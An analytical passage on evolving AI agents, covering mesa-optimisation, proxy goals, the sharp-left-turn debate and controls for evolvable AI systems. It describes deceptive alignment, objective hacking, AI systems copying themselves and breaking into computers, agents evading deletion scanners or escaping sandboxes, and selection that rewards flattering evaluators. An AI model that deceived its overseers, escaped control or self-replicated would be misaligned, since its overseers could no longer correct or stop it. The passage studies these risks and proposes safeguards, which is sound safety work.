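Suppose evolution has *P* bits of effort to spend on an agent that will face *N* types of task, each requiring a completely different behaviour. It can spend the effort on tuning ready-made responses, but then it has to divide the effort among the *N* types. It can also spend *f*(*x*) bits on giving the agent the ability to do *x* bits of searching for itself. The agent can use all of that ability on whichever task it faces. Each type of task therefore receives

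(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that evolution settles on the *x* that makes this as large as possible.

The model doesn't specify *f*. As an example, suppose *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each further bit of search adds more to *f* than the one before. The slope of the total is 1 − 2*x*/*N*, which is zero at *x* = *N*/2. Since *f*(*x*) can't exceed 1,000, *x* can't exceed √1,000, or about 31.6.

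| Task types (*N*) | Best *x* | Tuning per type | Total per type | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With ten types of task, the ability to search improves the total by only 2.5%, so it would hardly matter if evolution didn't produce it. With 100 types, it more than triples the total, and the total is highest when everything goes to search. The ceiling takes effect at about 63 types.

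Hubinger and colleagues compare this with plants and animals. Plants grow by fairly simple responses that evolution has tuned directly, while an animal with a brain can work out what to do in a place its ancestors never saw.

### How far to trust the model

They describe it as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and the most important one is that no two types of task have anything in common. Suppose instead that a tenth of the tuning helps with every type and only the rest has to be divided. With 100 types, each then receives 0.1 + 0.9/100, or 0.109, of the tuning effort, and the best *x* falls from 31.6 to 4.6. It never rises above 5, however many types there are. In this example, a small overlap between tasks therefore removes most of the pressure towards search.

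The tasks in earlier experiments overlapped much more than that. Chalmers's learning rules became more general with more tasks because a single rule could solve them all, which is impossible in the model. Both routes lead to a general procedure, but only the model's route depends on the agent searching for its own answers.

The number of task types, *N*, is also difficult to count because, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on how finely someone divides up the environment. A driving simulator that draws its weather and traffic at random produces a new situation every time, so *N* could be in the millions. But if the same reactions work in nearly all of those situations, *N* could also be one.

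A real search procedure needs several parts, such as a way to generate options, predict their results and compare them, and an agent with only two of the three may do no better than one with none. The cost function *f*(*x*) = *x*² leaves this out. It assumes that a little search takes very little effort, so evolution can build up the ability in small steps. Suppose instead that the parts take 500 bits before the first useful search, so that *f*(*x*) = 500 + *x*². With 44 types of task, the agent does better without search, at 22.7 bits per type compared with 22.4 with search. With 45 types, it does better if it builds the parts and puts all its remaining effort into search.

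Evolution by small mutations may never make that sudden switch, because each intermediate agent would have to survive while spending effort on parts that don't yet help. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Evolution can't reach a good design if every design close to it scores badly. An archive that keeps low-scoring agents, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, can help.

The model also treats a bit of search by the agent as equal to a bit of search by evolution, although the agent has to search during the task. Most networks have far less computation available during use than went into training them. Hubinger and colleagues thought that this favoured collections of ready-made responses in many systems of the time, with chess and Go as exceptions. The best programs for those games combined learned judgements with a hand-written tree search, and a network without the built-in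 search would plausibly have to learn something similar to play as well.

### Small genomes and short procedures

Search can also be useful because its description is short. Suppose an agent receives the map of a maze and has to output a route with 5,000 left-or-right turns. A genome that lists the turns needs 5,000 bits. A program that can find a route through any maze might need 1,000. If the genome can hold only 2,000 bits, only the program will fit, even if selection uses the same maze every time.

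The genomic bottleneck limits natural evolution in this way. Hubinger and colleagues call it an information funnel and think it may have favoured brains that search. Gradient descent usually sets every weight directly, so it has no such funnel, although other pressures towards simplicity remain. By the same reasoning, evolution has a funnel when the genome encodes a CPPN or a small learning rule, but not when it encodes each weight directly.

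A short description can also describe a procedure that does no searching. For example, the rule "keep following the wall on the left" finds a way through many mazes without comparing routes, and it is probably shorter than a search program. The g-networks were compact too, but they stored patterns of weights, so their compactness is not evidence of search either. A small genome favours compact procedures, and which kind evolves depends on the task and on what the encoding can express easily.

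Limits on computing time discourage search. If fitness includes a penalty for slow answers, evolution tends to favor agents with good responses already stored over agents that work them out. Memory makes search easier, because an agent that can store intermediate results can continue a calculation over many steps. HyperNEAT's Atari networks had a single hidden layer and gave an answer at every frame, so they could do little search, however varied the games. A recurrent network, or a harness that can call a language model repeatedly, can do much more.

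### Why an agent's goal may differ from its fitness measure

Even if an agent does search, we can't tell from its fitness score what it searches for. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach a door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same reward, so selection can't favour either. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first agent still goes to a door, but the second skilfully goes to a red object instead.

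Adding mazes helps to predict an agent's goal only if the possible goals score differently in them. If the doors are all red, all square and all at the end of a corridor, at least four simple goals earn the same score: reaching doors, red things, square things or the ends of corridors. Painting the doors random colors rules out red things, but adding 1,000 more mazes of the same kind rules out nothing. To predict an agent's goal, it is therefore more useful to know which features stayed constant across all the tasks than how many tasks there were.

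Selection can fail to distinguish between agents with different goals even when the environment contains evidence of which goal is rewarded. For example, suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light rather than the press, but an agent that wants to press buttons and one that wants light will both press as often as they can. An evolutionary algorithm that receives only a total score at the end of the trial has even less information, because the score doesn't show when the reward arrived.

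There are also reasons to expect a substitute goal, or proxy, instead of the base objective itself:

- A proxy saves computation. If avoiding pain usually helps survival, evolution can build in the dislike of pain. Without it, a child would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of having children 20 years later.
- A proxy can be easier to describe. Food and pain are closely connected to the senses. For early humans to care directly about their genes, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA, because nothing they saw or felt could have told them about it.
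- A proxy can be useful earlier. Knowing how food relates to reproduction is worth little to an animal that can't yet find food, so evolution by small steps is likely to produce the simpler goal first.

The second reason is that a tight limit on genome size, which may make search more likely, also leaves less room to specify what the search is for.

A proxy can work well throughout selection and fail afterwards. A hypothetical cleaning robot that tries to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible cleans well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot wants as little matter as possible to exist, and it cleans because it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. It gets worse at its job when its understanding improves. Good behaviour by a less capable version of such an agent is poor evidence about how a more capable version will behave.

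Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, an extreme case in which an agent understands the base objective and scores well on it only because doing so serves some other goal. Such an agent would behave well in any test it could recognise. Ofria's self-copying programs also behaved differently inside and outside a test, but they were not deceptively aligned, because they had no understanding or goals.

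### The argument from human evolution

Human evolution is the one case where a selection process produced general intelligence, and humans don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness, the measure biologists often use to describe that process. This measure counts an individual's own offspring and its effect on relatives who carry the same genes. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but many people now use contraception, and most never think about how common their genes will be in the next generation.

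Nate Soares used this comparison in an argument about AI, which *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (TekhneMakre and Cannell, 2023) quotes and disputes. Apes ate and mated out of hunger and pleasure because they couldn't reason about genetic fitness. Humans can reason about it, but they did not start eating and mating for its sake. Soares infers that an AI might behave well until its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas, and that its good behaviour would not extend with them. He calls this a sharp left turn.

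A drive can outlast the conditions in which it had useful results, so the reason it evolved doesn't guarantee what it will do later. Contraception is a clear example, since it lets people act on their sex drive without having children. The human case is much weaker evidence that an AI's behaviour will become unrecognisably different from what people selected for, because most people still want children and take care of them. The two conclusions are easy to confuse, but most of the dispute concerns the second.

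### Whether evolution selected for fitness at all

Some critics reject the premise that selection is for fitness. Suppose a breeder has 100 pale moths and 100 dark ones, and lets 80 of the pale moths and 40 of the dark ones breed. If each moth that breeds has two offspring, the pale moths average 1.6 offspring and the dark ones 0.8. If the breeder prefers dark moths the next year, these numbers may reverse. The breeder selects for a colour in both years. Fitness measures how strongly the breeder favoured each colour, so it seems odd to say that the breeder selects for fitness.

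*Concepts of Fitness and Selection* supports this reading. It examines four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why the basic theory of evolution doesn't need the word "fitness".

On this view, evolution gave humans many separate desires that they still have, such as for sex, for children and for their children's safety. Families also limited their size long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, have had fewer children than farmers, who can use them as workers. Contraception may therefore be a new way of satisfying an old mixture of desires. Consistently selecting an AI for one trait would resemble evolution's selection of humans to care for their children, a trait that has lasted.

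Natural selection is more constrained than a breeder in which colours it can favour, because those colours must help animals survive and reproduce. Dark moths spread in polluted parts of England because birds overlooked them on blackened trees, and pale moths recovered when the air became cleaner. The argument from contraception requires only that some drives used to lead reliably to children and now do so less often, so it doesn't depend on evolution having had a single target.

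An artificial evolutionary run settles part of this dispute, because its fitness function is a definite formula in a program. But the critics' point still applies in another form, because selection favours the behaviours that raised the score in the tasks used, whatever the experimenter meant the formula to measure. A prediction should therefore start from those behaviours. For example, Krcah's formula was supposed to reward jumping, but it rewarded tall poles that fell over.

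### Learning within a lifetime

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human history reflects an unusual arrangement that AI developers have no reason to copy. Evolution updates genomes only once per generation, while a brain learns constantly, making about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years at two per second. Almost all of that learning used to disappear at death, and progress became much faster once people could pass some of it on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

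To reproduce this, he says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. build an inner learning process whose own objective contains nothing about human values;
2. give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process;
3. let it run without supervision or correction.

Ordinary training of a large model uses most of its computation on one long run, so there is no comparable amount of wasted learning that could be put to use.

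Pope also argues that the use of contraception today does not show what a single trained network will do when its inputs change. People today learn afresh from their own surroundings, rather than learning in an ancestral environment and then moving to a modern one. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore like two training runs of the same system on different data.

This objection is strong when the comparison is with a network whose weights stay fixed after training, but weaker when it is with evolved agents that learn. In that case selection acts on the genome, which is largely the same in ancestral and modern humans. The human genome was selected in one environment and has produced different behaviour in another, and an experimenter who evolves a learning rule needs to worry about the same outcome.

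The proportions are still very different. The agents evolved by Pedersen and colleagues learn for eight episodes, which amounts to far fewer than a billion updates. Their learning rule also receives the task's reward, whereas no human ancestor could sense how widely its genes were spreading. An evolved agent's learning can therefore stay closer to its fitness measure than human learning did. An experimenter loses this advantage if the agent has to learn without that reward after selection.

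Byrnes gives the best reply in defense of the sharp left turn. In the discussion of his *Sharp Left Turn Discourse* (2025), he compares the human genome to a machine-learning system's code, not its trained weights. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and no outside intelligence gave them bigger brains or better training data. AI models, by contrast, had improved because people supplied such things. Byrnes expects a future system to accumulate new knowledge by itself in any subject, and he thinks its goals might not survive the resulting changes in what it understands and can do.

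A commenter replied to Byrnes that developers can specify what they want in much more detail than evolution specified reproduction through hunger and pain, and can correct each model before building the next. Byrnes answered that the systems available at the time did not learn in the open-ended way he had in mind, so their good behaviour could not settle the question. Pope also regards repeated learning from self-generated data as the riskier route to sudden progress, because feedback could carry a system away from human values. He and Byrnes agree that this kind of learning could cause such a drift, but disagree about how likely the drift is.

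### Humans as an evolutionary success

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts the comparison with evolution but draws the opposite conclusion. Measured by copies of its genes, our species has done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. A serious mismatch between brains and evolution should have left traces of species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing and die out, but we have found none. Cannell concedes that we would not be here to look if our own species had failed that way, but we could still have found the remains of others.

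TekhneMakre objects that selection mostly favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they make the species more numerous. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but lowers everyone's offspring by up to 20% as it spreads. In a population of 1,000, half carry the gene, so everyone's offspring are down by 10%. The 500 carriers leave 495 descendants and the 500 non-carriers leave 450. The gene's share rises from 50% to 52.4%, while the population falls to 945. Once every member carries the gene, the population shrinks by 12% per generation.

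Measured by relative frequency, many people could do much better than they do. Few men are interested in donating sperm, although it is an easy way to have more children. Few people would give up enjoying music or scenery to have more descendants. TekhneMakre also points out that a large population may be a side effect. People invented technology for other reasons, and the power it gave them has, for now, also increased their numbers. What people do once they no longer need to reproduce to get what they want would be better evidence.

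Cannell answers that selection also works on groups and species, which can favour defences against harmful genes, and that failing to reproduce is normal for individuals in many species. Some people do try very hard to have as many children as possible. A brain that runs on 20 watts can't calculate the genetic consequences of every action, so proxies may be the best it can do. This agrees with the reasons Hubinger and colleagues give for expecting proxies. Cannell also considers it circular to use a predicted human failure as evidence that AI will fail.

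The discussion persuaded TekhneMakre that it makes little sense to credit evolution with a goal that humans could betray, because evolution doesn't plan. TekhneMakre kept the narrower claim that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that try to do another. Cannell's evidence about population size doesn't contradict that claim, because he agrees that individuals vary widely in how far they pursue their own genetic success. He claims that the species did well despite this variation.

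That success may depend on there being many individuals. If people's goals differ from reproduction in different ways, the differences partly cancel in a large population. Cannell accepts that the comparison is much less reassuring if a single AI suddenly gains control of the world. Evolved agents may lack this protection even in large numbers. Averaging over 100 agents reduces independent differences to about a tenth of their size, but it does not reduce a difference they all inherited from the same ancestor. Many evolutionary runs also end with someone choosing one agent and discarding the rest.

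### What can be predicted about an evolved generalist

We can predict an evolved agent's performance most safely on new tasks drawn in the same way as those used for selection, and we can do so without knowing its goals. If an agent passes all of 300 such tasks, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass them all only about 5% of the time. The estimate holds for further tasks from the same source, as long as the agent doesn't change and those 300 tasks weren't used to select it.

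Once a feature that was constant during selection changes, the test score no longer supports a numerical prediction of what the agent will do. A person can still list the goals that would have earned the same score and build a situation in which those goals lead to different actions, such as the maze with a blue door and a red ball. If the agent goes to the door, it is probably not after red things, but it could still be after square shapes or corridor ends. If it goes to the ball, the next step is to block the direct path. An agent that finds an unfamiliar way round is more likely to be aiming for the ball, while one that pushes against the barrier may only have a habit of moving towards red. These tests can rule out goals on the list, but not a goal nobody thought of, and they can't expose an agent that recognises the test.

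More capable versions of an agent need their own tests. An agent that can search may find a new strategy when it gets more time, more memory or a better model of its surroundings, as the sweeping robot did when it learned to scatter dust. Testers can improve these one at a time in a simulator and check for changes in what the agent does as well as how well it does it.

If an agent learns, its genome alone doesn't identify what is being tested, because the same genome can produce different habits in different surroundings. Good performance in one lifetime is weak evidence of good performance in the next, so tests have to cover complete lifetimes in new environments, including some without the reward that guided learning during selection.

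## Keeping an evolutionary process under human control

Testing can rule out some of the goals an agent might have, but not all of them. Anyone who runs an evolutionary algorithm has a second safeguard, because they can choose which candidates leave offspring. They can delete an agent that turns out badly and breed from another, but only while people control the copying.

### Breeders and ecosystems

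In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish two ways AI systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without anyone setting criteria, and whatever copies itself successfully becomes common.

The charger example was a breeder scenario, because a program measured each robot's final distance and copied the best genomes. Suppose instead that each robot copied its own genome into a spare body whenever its battery was full. Robots that found the charger would still spread, but so would a robot that parked in front of it and kept the others away.

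In Tierra, a digital ecosystem that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper by Müller and colleagues, parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs also evolved, and cheats invaded them.

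Müller and colleagues think that current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and they give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example because its agents rewrite their own code. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), pointing out that people chose the benchmarks that determined which agents reproduced and that no agent copied itself outside the experiment. He is right that the designers kept control of selection and copying, but they left the mutations to the agents.

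### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues argue that AI differs from livestock because developers select for cognitive ability, and people control other species through their greater cognitive ability. Each round of successful breeding could therefore weaken the breeder's control, whereas breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it harder to keep in a field. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an organism doesn't need superior intelligence to cause harm, since even the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

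Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that ability in one area can grow without any loss of control. It is less informative about agents that write software and deal with people, because those skills, unlike skill at chess, could help an agent get around a restriction.

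Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, give another reason why breeding might go wrong, which applies even if agents are not selfish and do not try to escape. As systems become more complex, breeders can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare failures. An agent that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses would have a 97% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

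Once programs can copy themselves, imperfect control can also favour the ones that evade it. Suppose a scanner deletes 99% of a program's unauthorised copies. The next scan will delete 99% of the survivors' descendants too if the survivors were just lucky, but it will miss most of them if the survivors had an advantage that their offspring inherit. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over reproduction has to be complete. Boudry accepts that selection works this way on programs that have already escaped, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe.

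### Whether competition favours selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that the selection of AI systems has already begun to go wrong. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems meet all three. There are many different ones, companies and users copy some more than others, and new systems keep features of successful old ones.

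*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) summarises the rest of Hendrycks's argument. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as when it helps relatives or when others return the favour, and these conditions are unlikely to hold between advanced AI systems and people. Competition should therefore favour systems that look after their own survival and gain power at our expense. These systems would also evolve far faster than any organism. Hendrycks does not expect them to seek power without limit, since an agent that takes power-seeking to an extreme can lose fitness.

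Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people is often killed or prevented from breeding. The three conditions can hold no matter who or what does the selecting, so they aren't enough to predict selfishness. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires blind selection, in which no one with foresight chooses what reproduces. Boudry and Friederich call AI "domesticated" as long as people control its reproduction. They warn that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because people also breed fighting dogs, and armies may want lethal machines.

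Boudry and Friederich's reply depends on breeders being able to recognise selfishness, and an AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide the trait. They answer that a system would already have to be selfish to have a motive for hiding it, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that in a truly Darwinian account, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

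However, deception can spread without a motive. Ofria's self-copying programs had none, yet his test favoured programs that stopped copying themselves while he was testing them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes the general problem that if the fitness a human operator assigns is the sum of real usefulness and a contribution from deception, selection raises the sum. Suppose one agent does work worth 70 points and reports it accurately, while another does work worth 60 points but makes it look 15 points better. The operator gives them 70 and 75 and breeds from the second, unintentionally selecting for deception even if the agent had no intent to deceive.

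This means that human selection can favour a trait that the breeder would reject if they could see it. It supports only part of Hendrycks's argument, however, because an agent that flatters its evaluators does not necessarily seek power or try to survive.

#### Many breeders

Another objection is that a company selecting for docility may not be the only breeder, since anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues point out that platforms may then select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries for the ability to attack, which they think looks more like ecology than animal husbandry.

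Boudry replies that domestication has usually had many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs in different directions according to their own preferences, without a central plan. An AI system bred for fraud is still serving a human purpose. That point is correct and helps to identify the cause of a harm, but the fraud harms its victim either way. Having many breeders also makes control harder, since a company can't recall every copy of a public model or stop other people from breeding from it.

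Boudry and Friederich concede that competing companies can produce an outcome that none of them intended. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy and conclude that ruthless competition need not have the same results as blind selection.

Lewontin's conditions establish only that some traits will spread. To establish his conclusion, Hendrycks would also have to show that selfish systems get copied more often in the AI market, that their successors inherit the trait, and that developers can't or won't remove it. Boudry and Friederich would have to show that the people doing the selecting can detect dangerous traits and have reason to reject them, and that people will still control copying as it becomes cheaper, since the history of dogs shows only that this is possible.

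#### How close uncontrolled copying is

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that it would be dangerous if AI systems reproduced without supervision, or "went feral", and supports the controls they propose. They disagree mainly about how soon this could happen. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues wrote in their original paper that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that most self-improving systems were still in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can affect. In their July reply to Boudry, they cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems had broken into computers to do so.

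They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution. A program that makes exact copies of itself can spread, but it can't adapt without variation that its descendants inherit. According to Boudry and Friederich, most computer viruses lack such variation. A language-model agent could introduce it by editing its own prompts or code, so an agent that can already copy itself may need little more to evolve.

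### What people can control

A system's design partly determines whether it could start to evolve on its own. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties before deployment. The table applies their list to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Agents can create new agents by themselves | No; a parent makes an offspring only when an outer program selects it |
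| Changes persist in descendants | Yes, in the agent's code |
| Something produces variation | Yes; agents rewrite their code |
| Something selects among the variants | Yes; benchmark scores |
| Agents can act on an outside environment | Only through commands and file edits inside a sandbox |

Three of the five are fully present, as they must be in any system that evolves its own code. The precautions therefore depend on the first and last rows, along with limits on what the agents may change and a record of their changes.

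Control over copying matters most, because it lets people stop a run after any other precaution has failed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the outer program started each new agent and ended the run, and the agents couldn't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. A system in everyday use needs more safeguards. Müller and colleagues want a person to approve any action an AI system takes to deploy or host itself. Rana and Singh would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computers on their own. They would also require every variant to carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke, though this helps only on machines that refuse to run unsigned copies.

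Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits, so that a faulty or harmful command could not damage the host computer and an agent stuck in a loop would eventually stop. If a sandbox has a gap and getting out raises an agent's score, selection will favour agents that get out. It is therefore safer to make sure that nothing outside the sandbox could improve the score, for instance by keeping the test answers off any connected machine. Rana and Singh recommend logging risky actions independently of the agent and testing in advance whether it still shuts down on command in unfamiliar conditions.

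**Permitted mutations.** The agents could change their own tools and procedures, but not the weights of the language model they called. The later hyperagents could also rewrite the procedure for improving agents. Humans should keep control of the rules for evaluation and for choosing parents longest, because an agent that can edit them can change what counts as success. A limit on added lines, such as the one Xu used, would also leave reviewers less code to read.

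**The fitness measure.** The Darwin Gödel Machine's main score came from benchmark tests, which are harder to manipulate than a person's impression. Objective hacking still occurred in the side experiment, so the program that calculates a score should use evidence from a source that the agents can't edit. People could also narrow the range of tasks to discourage internal search, but this would work against the aim of evolving a generalist.

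The archive kept the code of every working agent and recorded its parent. If someone finds a dangerous edit, this record identifies all the descendants that may have inherited it. The best SWE-bench agent had an ancestor from iteration 4, so a fault introduced that early could have survived in it. Tracing becomes harder when systems combine edits from two lineages, as DarwinX does, or when developers borrow features from unrelated models. Müller and colleagues propose reviewing adapters (small sets of added weights), fine-tuned versions and merged models as genetic material. Rana and Singh would add prompts, memories, tool libraries and deployment settings to the record.

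All these controls were easier for Zhang, Hu and colleagues to apply because they were one team running one experiment, whereas nobody has the same authority over an openly available model.

### Research problems from 2019 and 2020

Researchers in evolutionary computation had raised many of these problems before language-model agents existed. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) discusses how familiar safety problems arise when a system evolves. These include scores that candidates can exploit, harmful side effects that the score ignores, and dangerous behaviour during trials.

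Work on exploitable scores has advanced furthest, and recent examples include the objective-hacking experiment and Hu and Tang's measurements of the winner's curse. DarwinX partly addresses side effects by limiting how much an edit may reduce performance on other tasks, but it can protect only abilities that someone has thought to test. Sandboxes deal with dangerous trials for software agents, but not for robots that have to learn in the physical world.

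*Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, a 2017 paper by Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley, describes a method that calculates how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs and makes smaller changes to the sensitive ones. These mutations are "safe" in the sense that they are unlikely to wreck the network's existing behaviour, so they tend to preserve harmful behaviour too.

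Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between control and creativity as the central problem with searches meant to keep producing new things indefinitely. People run such a search to get results they couldn't have specified, so they can't list in advance everything it should avoid. COvolve shows the tension on a small scale, because the helper functions that keep its tasks solvable also limit what the language model can invent. There has been much less progress on predicting what an open-ended search will produce, which would let people restrict only its dangerous results.

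### Looking inside an evolved network

All these controls would be more useful if a breeder could see how a network works, rather than having to select on behaviour alone. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) asked whether the way a network was found affects how orderly it is inside.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was generated by a CPPN, a network that calculated how each point should look from its position. Visitors picked the pictures they liked from a small set, and mutation produced the next set. Other visitors could continue from a saved picture. Over many steps, people arrived at recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple, although no fitness function rewarded them.

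Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks of the same layout to produce the same pictures. Because these networks turn positions into an image, each neuron's activity can also be drawn as an image, which shows what that neuron contributes. The trained networks matched the evolved ones in output but differed from them internally. In the evolved skull network, neurons represented regular features such as the symmetry of the face, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, the neurons' images looked like disorderly fragments, and changing one weight tended to distort several parts of the picture. The paper calls the trained network's pattern a "fractured entangled representation".

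The result shows that networks with very different internal structures can produce identical outputs, so testing the outputs can't reveal which structure a network has. It also suggests why the structure matters, since a person could adjust the skull's mouth in the evolved network without damaging the eyes. A breeder would want to correct an agent's faults in the same way.

The Picbreeder comparison is very weak evidence about large agents. Its networks are tiny, each produces one picture, and none of them chooses actions or pursues a goal. The Picbreeder networks also grew gradually from simpler ones, with people of varied tastes choosing each step, while gradient descent worked toward a finished picture from the start. We can't tell how much of the order came from evolution, gradual growth or human choice. Most evolved agents have parents selected by score rather than by people, so they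 may not share the advantage at all.

A harness is easier to inspect because people can read its code. But it calls a language model with billions of weights set by gradient descent, and people cannot tell from the harness's code how that model will choose what to do next.
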